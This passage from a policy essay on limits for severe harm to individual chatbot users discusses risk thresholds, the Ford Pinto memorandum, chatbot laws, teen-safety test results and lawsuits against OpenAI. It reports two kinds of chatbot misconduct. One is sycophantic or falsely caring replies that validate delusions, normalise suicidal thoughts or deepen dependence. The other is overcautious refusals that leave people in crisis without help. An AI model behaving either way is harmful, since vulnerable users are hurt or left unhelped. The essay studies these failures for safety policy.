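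Campos and colleagues would do most of this work before the final training run, when no release date is pressing. In the April 2025 case, OpenAI would have agreed on how much sycophancy was too much before it knew that users liked HH.

### What carries over from mass harm

Koessler and colleagues wrote about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they note that their tools probably suit many other harms to society. The case against deciding afterwards how much harm is acceptable is the same for any kind of harm. Harm to individuals suits a numerical limit better in one way, because it recurs and a developer can find out within months that a limit on bad responses was too loose or too strict.

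A common objection to limits on AI is that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has countless effects that its maker cannot foresee or take responsibility for. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern and suggest counting only direct effects. Harm to users of a company's own app would still count, since it is among the most direct effects.

Their main practical advice fits individual harm less well. They recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and then relying on those thresholds. Capability is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person, so the limit would have to be used to set a maximum rate of bad responses instead.

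### When the estimates are poor

Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main argument against limits. For severe individual harm, the unreliability comes mostly from c, the chance that a bad response causes severe harm. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, and people in a company will probably repeat a figure like "8.3 expected harms" without its caveats.

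But a very rough estimate is enough when it is far from the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 severe harms a year and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. An estimate of 200 then means at least 20 harms, which is too many, and an estimate of 0.5 means at most 5, which is within the limit. The error matters only for estimates between 1 and 100, where the company needs a default, such as holding the update until it knows more or assuming a pessimistic value of c. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms, which favours caution about deaths.

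They conclude that, for now, limits on risk should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a limit might oblige the company to tell its board, run more tests or get permission to continue. That seems right for a limit on estimated deaths, but the pass mark derived from that limit can be binding, because the company can measure bad responses in a test.

Executives who decide by instinct, without a number, that an update is safe know no more about c, and they never have to write down a guess that somebody else could correct.

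### Gaming the number

A limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If three teams estimate e, f and c, and each understates its figure by 30%, the final estimate is only about a third of what it should be, even though no team has distorted its own figure drastically. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the final estimate. This would help with c, where there is little data and a lot of room for judgement.

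The company can also train its model to pass the test without making it safer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users (2026)*, which tested chatbots in simulated crises, describes several cases of warm but harmful replies. In one, the chatbot's sympathy deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. A model trained to sound caring would do well on a test of warmth but might do more harm.

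Hidden test conversations reduce this problem but don't remove it. The problem affects every pass mark, including those at companies with no limit on harm, so it is mainly a reason to keep experienced people talking to the model as well.

### A licence to harm up to the limit

Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend". The comparison is useful for planning, but it is unappealing when the harms being budgeted are suicides. A company with a limit of 10 severe harms and an estimate of 4 could stay within its limit while releasing an update that adds 5 more because it makes conversations livelier.

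This objection holds against a numerical limit used alone. The usual remedy is to combine the limit with ALARP, the British duty from the previous section, so that the company must keep reducing harm even below the limit. The livelier update would then be unacceptable if the company could get most of the liveliness without the harm.

A company could also lower the limit as its models improve, say from 10 to 6 after a year in which harm measured 4. But staff who expect this have a reason not to do too well, and a lucky year could lead to a limit that nobody can meet. The duty to make reasonable improvements seems the better safeguard.

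Companies without a limit can also add five harms for the sake of liveliness. They just have no point at which they must stop.

### The Ford Pinto

Lawyers may have a more practical worry, which is that a written tolerance for deaths would be read aloud in court. The usual example is a memorandum about burn deaths from the Ford Motor Company, which people associate with its small car, the Pinto. Mother Jones (1977) published the figures:

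| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | **$137 million** |

Ford wrote the memorandum containing this calculation in 1973, after the Pinto was already on sale, to argue against a proposed federal rule. The memorandum concerns fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, whereas the notorious Pinto fires followed rear-end collisions. It covers 12.5 million vehicles from all manufacturers and uses the federal road safety regulator's value of a life. In the popular version of the story, which MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* largely repeats, Ford instead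 used the calculation to decide against an $11 repair to the Pinto.

The number of victims is also in dispute. According to WardsAuto, a trade publication, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz found that the fires killed far fewer people than the wilder claims suggested.

None of this clears Ford. In May 1972, another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. The appeal court upheld the verdict against Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981).

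Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at about 20 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew this and went ahead to save money. The court also cited a report on how much Ford would save by putting off repairs, which managers discussed in April 1971, two years before the famous memorandum.

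The court found evidence of a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Because it was reviewing a verdict, it had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the winning side. The jury had awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge made him accept $3.5 million instead.

Writing down an analysis of acceptable harm carries a legal risk. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an imaginary case about a car accident. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that the size of the awards also depended on how the analysis was presented. These were mock jurors, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a case about a chatbot, but there is little reason to expect jurors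 to be more sympathetic to an AI company that had set a written limit of ten deaths a year.

Viscusi thinks courts should judge a company's safety decision rather than its analysis, and that punishing companies for weighing risk against cost discourages them from thinking about safety. His *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* suggests that this has already happened. He says General Motors, which mishandled a recall of faulty ignition switches, did little systematic weighing of risk and cost, and that car makers' experience in court may be part of the reason.

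Having no number would not protect an AI company much. The evidence against Ford included crash tests and testimony about what managers knew, and an AI company's test scores and internal messages could be used in the same way. Ford's case suffered because the company knew of a danger and a cheap remedy and did nothing. A company whose limit came with a duty to make cheap repairs would at least have a record of making them. The judge in *Grimshaw* also told the jury that the law did not require Ford to build the safest possible car.

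The memorandum also differs from a tolerable-harm threshold in that it sets no maximum number of deaths, and its conclusion depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. If that value had been about $690,000 instead of $200,000, the benefits of the change would have exceeded its costs in the same table.

### Deaths and convenience

Some people object to setting any number, because they think no rate of suicide is acceptable in exchange for a more pleasant chatbot, however many people enjoy it. Simply adding up benefits and harms does lead to some repellent conclusions. If an update saves 100 million people ten minutes a week, it saves nearly 99,000 years of human time in a year. If each death takes away 50 years of life, that saving would outweigh almost 2,000 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would accept that many deaths to save other people ten minutes a week.

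This doesn't mean the limit should be zero, though, because no company could meet that limit without shutting down its product. Even an excellent model will sometimes misread a suicidal person, just as a doctor will. Shutting down a chatbot would also end the help it gives to people in danger.

A more defensible version of the objection restricts which benefits can justify harm. Preventing other severe harms might justify a severe harm that the company knows how to prevent at reasonable cost, but ordinary convenience never could. Koessler and colleagues observe that limits on risk tend to reflect an ethics of total welfare, but their designers can build in fairness, for example through stricter limits for vulnerable groups. Under such a rule, the number would cover only the harm that remained after the company had made every reasonable repair.

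The source of the benefit figures also matters. Maritime regulators used a ratio from aviation to decide how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh the risk of one death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Applied to a chatbot, this method would count flattery as a benefit whenever it kept people subscribing. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, and the chatbot case seems a good example.

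### People the chatbot helps

A model can also prevent severe harm, for example by talking somebody through a bad night, recognising the symptoms of a stroke, or explaining which painkillers are dangerous together. Stricter behaviour can take this help away. If a chatbot answers every mention of suicide with only a telephone number, it will rarely say anything terrible, but some people will close the app and talk to nobody.

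The table uses the company from the first section, which has two million users a year in dangerous situations. The figures for the stricter model are invented.

| | Current model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a harmful reply | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Severe harms from those replies | 40 | 10 |
| People who leave without help that the current model would have given | 0 | 200,000 |
| Severe harms that this help would have prevented | 0 | 40 |
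| **Total severe harms** | **40** | **50** |

The stricter model looks four times as safe if we count only harmful replies, but it does more harm overall, assuming the lost help would have saved one in 5,000 of the people who left. If that help would have saved about one in 6,700, the two models would be equally harmful.

Nobody knows the real figure. The nearest evidence comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection (2026)*, which ran 150 conversations with each chatbot across three levels of severity. It counted behaviours rather than grading replies right or wrong, because there is no single correct reply to a person who declines help. Dropping the referral after a refusal may be harmful, and so may presenting the chatbot as a substitute for other help. The study can't show how many real people would have left.

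A company can deal with part of this by counting a reply as a failure if it leaves a person in danger without help that the chatbot could safely have given. The company would need a separate value of c for such replies, since a useless answer is probably less dangerous than encouragement. Tests should also include harmless questions, as Anthropic's tests on suicide do.

### Gross harm or net harm

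Gross harm is the number of people a chatbot harms when a good response would have spared them, including those it wrongly refuses to help. Net harm is that number minus the people it saves. A limit on net harm could allow any number of avoidable deaths as long as the chatbot prevented more, so for most updates the limit should be on gross harm.

The hard cases are updates that save some people and harm others. For example, an update might prevent 60 suicides a year among adults but cause 20 among teenagers. It would meet a net limit because there would be 40 fewer deaths overall. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle for such trades from traditional risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if the organisation has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. But the teenagers would bear the added risk without getting any benefit. The obvious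 solution is to release the update only to adults, and a gross limit for each group would give the company a reason to do so.

Sometimes no such solution exists. If the 60 and the 20 are all adults whom nobody can tell apart beforehand, each of them is probably safer with the update, and blocking it would result in 40 more deaths a year. A strict gross limit leads to the wrong decision here. An exception seems justified if the update prevents more severe harm than it causes, the company can't separate the two effects, and no identifiable group is worse off.

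The exception should also require strong evidence, because lives saved are even harder to count than lives lost. People who say that a chatbot stopped them from killing themselves may be right, but some of them would have survived anyway. If a company counts deaths only when causation is proven, it should apply the same standard to lives saved and not rely on users' accounts alone.

Benefits to many users can therefore offset severe harm to a few only when those benefits consist of preventing other severe harms. Better code and more pleasant conversation still matter, because they give a company reason to spend money making a useful model safe rather than withdraw it.

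### Four alternatives to a limit on harm

A company could reject numerical limits on harm and rely on other methods. The two versions of GPT-4o from spring 2025 show how these methods differ:

| Method | HH, withdrawn after a few days | GG, the milder version that OpenAI kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expert veto | Probably blocked, since staff disliked its tone | Unclear |
| Pass mark on a proxy measure | Blocked, if a test covered sycophancy | Blocked only by a strict mark |
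| Safety case | Probably delayed, if a reviewer asked about sycophancy | Depends on the reviewer |
| Automatic rollback | Withdrawn perhaps a day or two sooner | Probably left in place |

**Expert veto.** Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, but the company has to decide how many objections should block an update. Suppose ten testers judge each update independently, each with a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous one and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one. If one objection is enough, the company stops 97% of dangerous updates but also 40% of good ones. If it takes three, the company stops only 1% of good updates but misses 38% of dangerous ones.

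Real testers talk to each other, so these figures are only a guide. Campos and colleagues would also separate the executive who oversees risk from those who make the risky decisions. Otherwise, the person who can veto a decision may also be responsible for meeting the deadline.

Pass marks are easy to apply to every update, but an overall score can hide the most serious failure. *SAFE-Teen (2026)*, a set of 22 criteria for conversations with adolescents, includes indirect signs of suicidal intent, abuse at home and emotional dependence. A model could meet 21 of the 22 criteria, or 95%, and still miss a suicide plan. The most serious criteria therefore need their own pass marks.

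Whether a model passes may also depend on which figure the company uses. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, the rate of serious harm was 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. If the limit were 15%, Claude Sonnet 5 would pass, but GPT-5.5 could pass or fail.

A good reviewer can challenge the weak points of a safety case, including on subjects that no test covers. But a safety case has to conclude that the risk is low enough. Without an explicit limit, whoever writes it decides what counts as low enough, usually after seeing the results.

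If a company agrees in advance on what will trigger an automatic rollback, it doesn't need an urgent meeting to decide whether to withdraw an update. Automatic rollback works best against sudden, obvious faults, but it can also be triggered by chance. A company that checks a harmless update every day for two weeks, at the usual 5% significance level, has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms matter because withdrawing an update can itself cause distress.

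None of the four methods specifies how much harm is too much. An explicit limit can, but applying it requires evidence from those methods.

### A combined rule for a behaviour update

The company from the first section has 200 million users and a limit of 10 severe harms a year. It wants to make its chatbot warmer. Its best guess is that one bad response in 1,000 causes severe harm, but it uses one in 500 to allow for error. The highest permissible rate of bad responses is then:

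**f ≤ 10 ÷ (2,000,000 × 1/500) = 0.0025, or 0.25%**

It could apply the following rule:

1. **Write down the numbers first.** Before anyone sees results, the company records the limit, its assumptions and the 0.25% maximum. Useless refusals count as bad responses. If an estimate is missing, the update waits.
2. **Test the update.** The company runs 10,000 realistic dangerous conversations. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.25%, it can accept at most 16 bad responses. It also compares the update with the best earlier version.
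3. **Ask the experts.** If three of ten testers object, the release stops until somebody has investigated. Only an executive with no stake in the launch date can overrule them, and must give reasons in writing.
4. **Write a short safety case.** It covers what the test leaves out, explains any cheap improvement that the company has decided against, and gives the evidence for any exception based on lives saved.
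5. **Release it to 1% of users for two weeks.** About 770 of them should reach a dangerous situation. At a rate of 0.25%, about two would get a bad response. Six or more trigger a rollback.
6. **Keep measuring.** After the full release, the company repeats the estimate every month and withdraws or repairs the update if the rate is too high.

The second and fifth steps catch different faults. If the true rate is 0.5%, twice the maximum, the test should produce about 50 bad responses, and the update will almost certainly fail. The trial would miss this fault about four times in five. But if the test conversations are unrealistic and the true rate among real users is 2%, the trial should produce about 15 bad responses and will almost certainly trigger the rollback. An update at the maximum of 0.25% would trigger it by chance about 1% of the time.

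The rule is strict. A model with a true rate of 0.2% is within the limit but would fail the test almost 80% of the time, because 10,000 conversations are too few to show that its rate is within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 97% of the time. If a model fails, the company can run a larger test or build a better model.

### Where the rule could fail

The rule could permit far too much harm if c is set too low. If one bad response in 100 causes severe harm, a model that just meets the 0.25% maximum will cause 50 severe harms a year, five times the limit, while passing every check. The company would have to learn of the error from hospital records, complaints or lawsuits, and then lower the maximum.

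A two-week trial would also miss harm that develops slowly, and simulated conversations might too. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse (2026)* cites research in which psychological risk builds up over many exchanges rather than coming from one unsafe response. To look for such harm after a change in warmth, the company could keep a small group of users on the old version for six months and compare them with everyone else, but everyone else would have the new version by then.

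A warmer model could also put more people in danger without responding worse to those already in it. If it draws lonely users into delusions, the number of people in dangerous situations might rise from two million to three million. Severe harms would then rise from 10 to 15, even though f stayed at 0.25%. The monthly check should therefore cover e as well as f, although a rise in e might only mean that people were confiding in it more.

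Like any fixed limit, the rule could also block an improvement, such as an update that cuts bad responses from 2% of dangerous situations to 1%. The company could allow such an update for three months while it works on a better one. But it would be tempted to extend the exception each time it expired, especially if the model was popular and a competitor had just released something new.

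## Who should set the limit

In the rule just described, the company chose its own limit of 10 severe harms a year. A less careful company could have chosen 100 and still followed every step. Lawmakers, outside testers, courts, experts and the public could also help set the limit, and several of them have already set standards for chatbots. None is known to have published a maximum rate of severe individual harm. The closest standard is a 95% pass mark from a testing institute that has no power to enforce it.

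### Companies

Companies have the best information for setting a limit. They know how many users they have, they can search conversations for signs of danger, and they can test a model before anyone else sees it. They can also correct a limit within days of learning it was too loose. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday models in May, June, August and October 2026. A regulator that took six months to review each update would have spent much of its time reviewing models that OpenAI had already replaced.

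But the company earns money from the release, and the people it may harm take no part in the decision. The same executives may choose the limit, approve the estimate of harm and be responsible for meeting the launch date. When OpenAI worried in October 2025 that its safer model was not connecting with users, it set a growth target but no target for the share of users in crisis.

OpenAI has asked for outside rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements and proposed that the laboratories agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, including standards for when development should slow or stop. They would start with monitoring for misaligned behaviour,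 in which a model pursues a goal in ways people did not intend.

These proposals mostly concern mass harm. OpenAI wants the national requirements to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models. That scope makes sense for biological weapons, but it would leave out a small companion app that runs on an older model and has many lonely users.

A shared standard on individual harm would still prevent companies from winning customers by loosening their limits. A company that adopts a strict limit alone may lose customers to a rival whose model is warmer and more flattering, and some of those customers may be the people the limit was meant to protect.

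It is difficult to get companies to agree on a strict limit. Suppose that five companies' chatbots respond badly in 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.5% of dangerous situations. If all five must agree, the limit will probably be no lower than 1.5%, because the company at 1.5% would otherwise have to withdraw its chatbot. The three companies with the lowest rates could agree on 0.6%, but the other two could decline to join.

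### Lawmakers and regulators

Four sets of rules bear on the question, and none of them names a tolerable rate of harm:

| Rule | Harm it covers | Who chooses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | The company |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The company |
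| New York's RAISE Act | Harm of the same size | The company |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm among users of companion chatbots | Nobody |

The EU code comes closest to making companies state a limit. A company that signs it must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The company must also explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a margin of safety. But the company writes the tiers and the acceptance criteria itself, so OpenAI and xAI were able to rewrite their frameworks to fit the code without publishing a tolerable probability of disaster.

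The code's rules on serious incidents do cover harm to a single person. A company must report a death to the authorities within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days. One suicide could therefore require a report, but it would not require the company to change or withdraw anything. Reporting also depends on whether the company thinks its model contributed to the harm. If 80,000 of a chatbot's users die by suicide each year for all sorts of reasons, as in the earlier example, the company has to decide which few of those deaths involved its model.

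SB 53 and the RAISE Act define how large a catastrophe must be, and leave developers to decide which model abilities might lead to one. Negotiation partly determined the number of victims. The RAISE Act set it at 100 when New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and later amendments brought the law into line with California's threshold of more than 50. These thresholds don't set a tolerable level of harm, because neither law permits a company to cause a smaller number of deaths.

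SB 243 addresses individual harm directly. Since January 2026, a company may not operate a companion chatbot in California without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

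The law requires a protocol but doesn't specify how often the protocol must work. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that count is hard to interpret without the number of people who needed one. For example, a company that reported referring 400,000 users would have missed about 5% of those who expressed suicidal thoughts if there were 420,000 of them, but half if there were 800,000.

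By September 2026, California's legislature had also passed SB 1119, on companion chatbots for children and teenagers. OpenAI supports the bill, which Lehane says would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. An auditor would be well placed to measure how often a safeguard fails, but someone would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk. The case for this view is strong, because deciding how much harm to tolerate mainly means deciding what some people may do to others, and regulators answer to governments that the public can vote out. Regulators can also be required to hold hearings, publish their reasons and defend them in court. Customers can leave a company, but that doesn't help people who have already been harmed.

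It does even less for people who never used the product. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Whatever the court decides about the cause, Adams had no say in how much risk OpenAI should take.

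Regulators have less data than companies, and a bad limit set by a regulator would bind every company. A legislator who voted for a maximum of 50 chatbot-related suicides a year would probably lose votes at the next election, which may be one reason that these laws prescribe protocols and reports instead. Technical agencies can publish such numbers more easily, as the FAA and HSE have done. An agency could also start with a maximum rate of bad responses in a test, which is easier to check than a number of deaths and easier to defend in public.

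### A pass mark of 95%

*How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, gives the clearest published number, a current minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. The institute tests for five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusions and other beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality.

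On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. According to its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half from 13 July to 17 August and half from 25 August to 28 September.

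The mental health test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the response | Before the launch | After the launch |
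|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Points to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gives at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT fell below 95% on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, impaired reality, and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, it gave a crisis resource 88% of the time, both before and after the launch. On disordered eating, it improved from 78% to 83%. These failures were a main reason for the "unacceptable risk" rating mentioned earlier. The rating came with a call for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

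These were mostly failures to refer a teenager to someone who could help. ChatGPT generally refused to supply methods of self-harm or plans for eating less, and the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of what it wrote after the launch to be sound. But it asked far fewer questions, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain. Nearly all its responses to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

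While a tester was posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two responses from a new version the user preferred. If OpenAI counts such answers when it compares versions before approving an update, people having psychotic episodes are helping to choose the next model.

The evidence that ChatGPT got worse is weaker than the evidence that it fell short. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six of 201 prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance. But the new teenage settings may not have caused it, because OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's everyday model on 6 August, partway through the first round of tests. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

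### OpenAI's reply

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Besides the dispute over parental alerts described earlier, OpenAI cited its own larger-scale data, in which ChatGPT had displayed hotline resources to users under 18 more often during the study period.

Both sides could be right about referrals. The institute's psychiatrists judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in 27 of the responses. Such a chatbot can show more hotlines overall while showing fewer to the people who need them. To rebut the institute's finding, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who got a referral.

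The institute's funders include makers of products it evaluates, and AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The institute says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment for factual errors but had no say over the rating. At its launch, the institute also announced a policy that keeps funders' current employees off its advisory board, according to TEACH Magazine.

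There is little sign that the money softened this verdict, since a funder is unlikely to want a demand that OpenAI stop serving teenagers. Funding could still have less visible effects on which products an institute tests or where it sets a threshold. A small levy on every AI company, paid to testers that the companies do not choose, would reduce that risk.

### What justifies 95%

The institute says it does not demand perfection, because humans make mistakes too, but that a threshold should favour vigilance when a miss can be fatal. It sets the number for each test plan, drawing on clinical guidance and expert advice, and may change it. These are good reasons for a high number, but they would support 90% or 99% about as well as 95%.

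One could try to derive the figure from a limit on harm. Suppose that a chatbot has 20 million teenage users, that 1% of them clearly disclose a crisis in a year, and that the tolerable rate is one severe harm per 20 million users. The highest permissible rate of missed referrals is then:

**f ≤ 1 ÷ (20,000,000 × 0.01 × c)**

If one missed referral in 10,000 leads to a severe harm that a referral would have prevented, f can be as high as 5%, so a pass mark of 95% is right. If one in 1,000 does, the pass mark should be 99.5%. The lower value of c, one in 10,000, is plausible for a missed referral, but nobody has measured it.

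The definition of success matters as much as the pass mark. The institute did not count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave that advice in 94% of its responses after the launch, so if it had counted, ChatGPT would have come within a point of the pass mark or exceeded it. The institute's definition is defensible because an adult in a troubled teenager's life may be part of the trouble. One test persona, a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, lives with an abusive father.

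The institute also points out that a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm an enormous number of children in one that millions use. This implies that 95% cannot be the right threshold for every product. If 1% of teenage users disclose a crisis, a product that just passes would miss 100 of those users if it has 200,000 teenage users, and 10,000 if it has 20 million.

Finally, a chatbot could pass by putting a hotline number under every message. The institute warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals that appear too often. A second threshold, capping the share of harmless conversations that get a crisis referral, would discourage such blanket referrals.

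The institute cannot make anyone meet its standard. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* describes the institute's work as "evaluation, not regulation". Its influence depends on parents, journalists and lawmakers paying attention to the results. They are more likely to do so if the institute publishes a pass mark, because anyone can then see how far a product fell short.

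### Courts

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Like the plaintiffs in the case against Ford, they argue that the company knew of a cheap remedy and left it out.

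Many other families have since sued. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, including the Raines' and one over the killing of Suzanne Adams, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. By 1 December, 33 cases had been coordinated, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

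None of these cases is known to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. An earlier case, over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used the companion app Character.AI, got past a first attempt to dismiss it in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company should have done.

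Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over its social media products. A state's settlement with OpenAI could include rules for future releases, which a payment to one family usually does not.

### How a verdict becomes a standard

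In a negligence case, the jury asks whether the company took reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm times its size:

**B < P × L**

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent 30 severe harms, each valued at $5 million. Preventing them is worth $150 million, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent. If it would prevent only three harms, worth $15 million, omitting it is not negligent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly. The reasoning resembles the British ALARP test, except that ALARP favours safety when the safeguard's cost and the value of the harm prevented are similar. Neither the negligence test nor ALARP sets a maximum number of harms.

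Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That should give AI companies a reason to estimate harm, since a company with no estimate will have trouble proving that the harm was small. But courts must first accept that a chatbot is a product, and companies can argue that it is closer to a service or to speech.

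A company may also argue that it had no duty to act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company would find this harder to argue if a user had repeatedly told the chatbot about a suicide plan, particularly if the company's own detector had flagged the messages. Accepting the argument would also give companies a reason not to look for warning signs.

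Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which can defeat every individual claim even when the total harm is large. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in some group would die by suicide in any case, and a flawed model raises this to 15. The model then accounts for a third of the deaths. But a plaintiff normally has to show that the model was more likely than not a cause of one particular death, and the statistics alone put that chance at one in three. In a group of a million people, the flaw would cause 50 deaths, and no family could win on those figures alone. Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger, which is why they matter so much in these suits.

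Lawsuits will also make a company pay too little if few of the people it harms sue. Suppose that a model causes 40 severe harms a year, worth $5 million each, and that only one in ten leads to a successful lawsuit. The company pays $20 million for $200 million of harm. A $50 million safeguard that would prevent 30 of the 40 harms would save the company only $15 million in damages, so the company would lose money by adopting it.

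Courts are also slow. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, before any trial. Companies will learn from a verdict what they should have done about that model, but they will have to work out what it implies for models with quite different faults. Still, unlike the other candidates, courts can compel a company to hand over its test results and internal messages and to compensate the people it harmed.

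### What experts prefer

The largest survey on the question comes from researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Each answer ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The experts had clear views on who should set thresholds:

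| Who should set them | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts agreed least with control by companies alone. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They also worried that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

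This is consistent with Koessler and colleagues, because a regulator can be the legitimate final decision-maker and still need other people's advice. The two sources are not fully independent, though, since Schuett also co-wrote the paper with Koessler.

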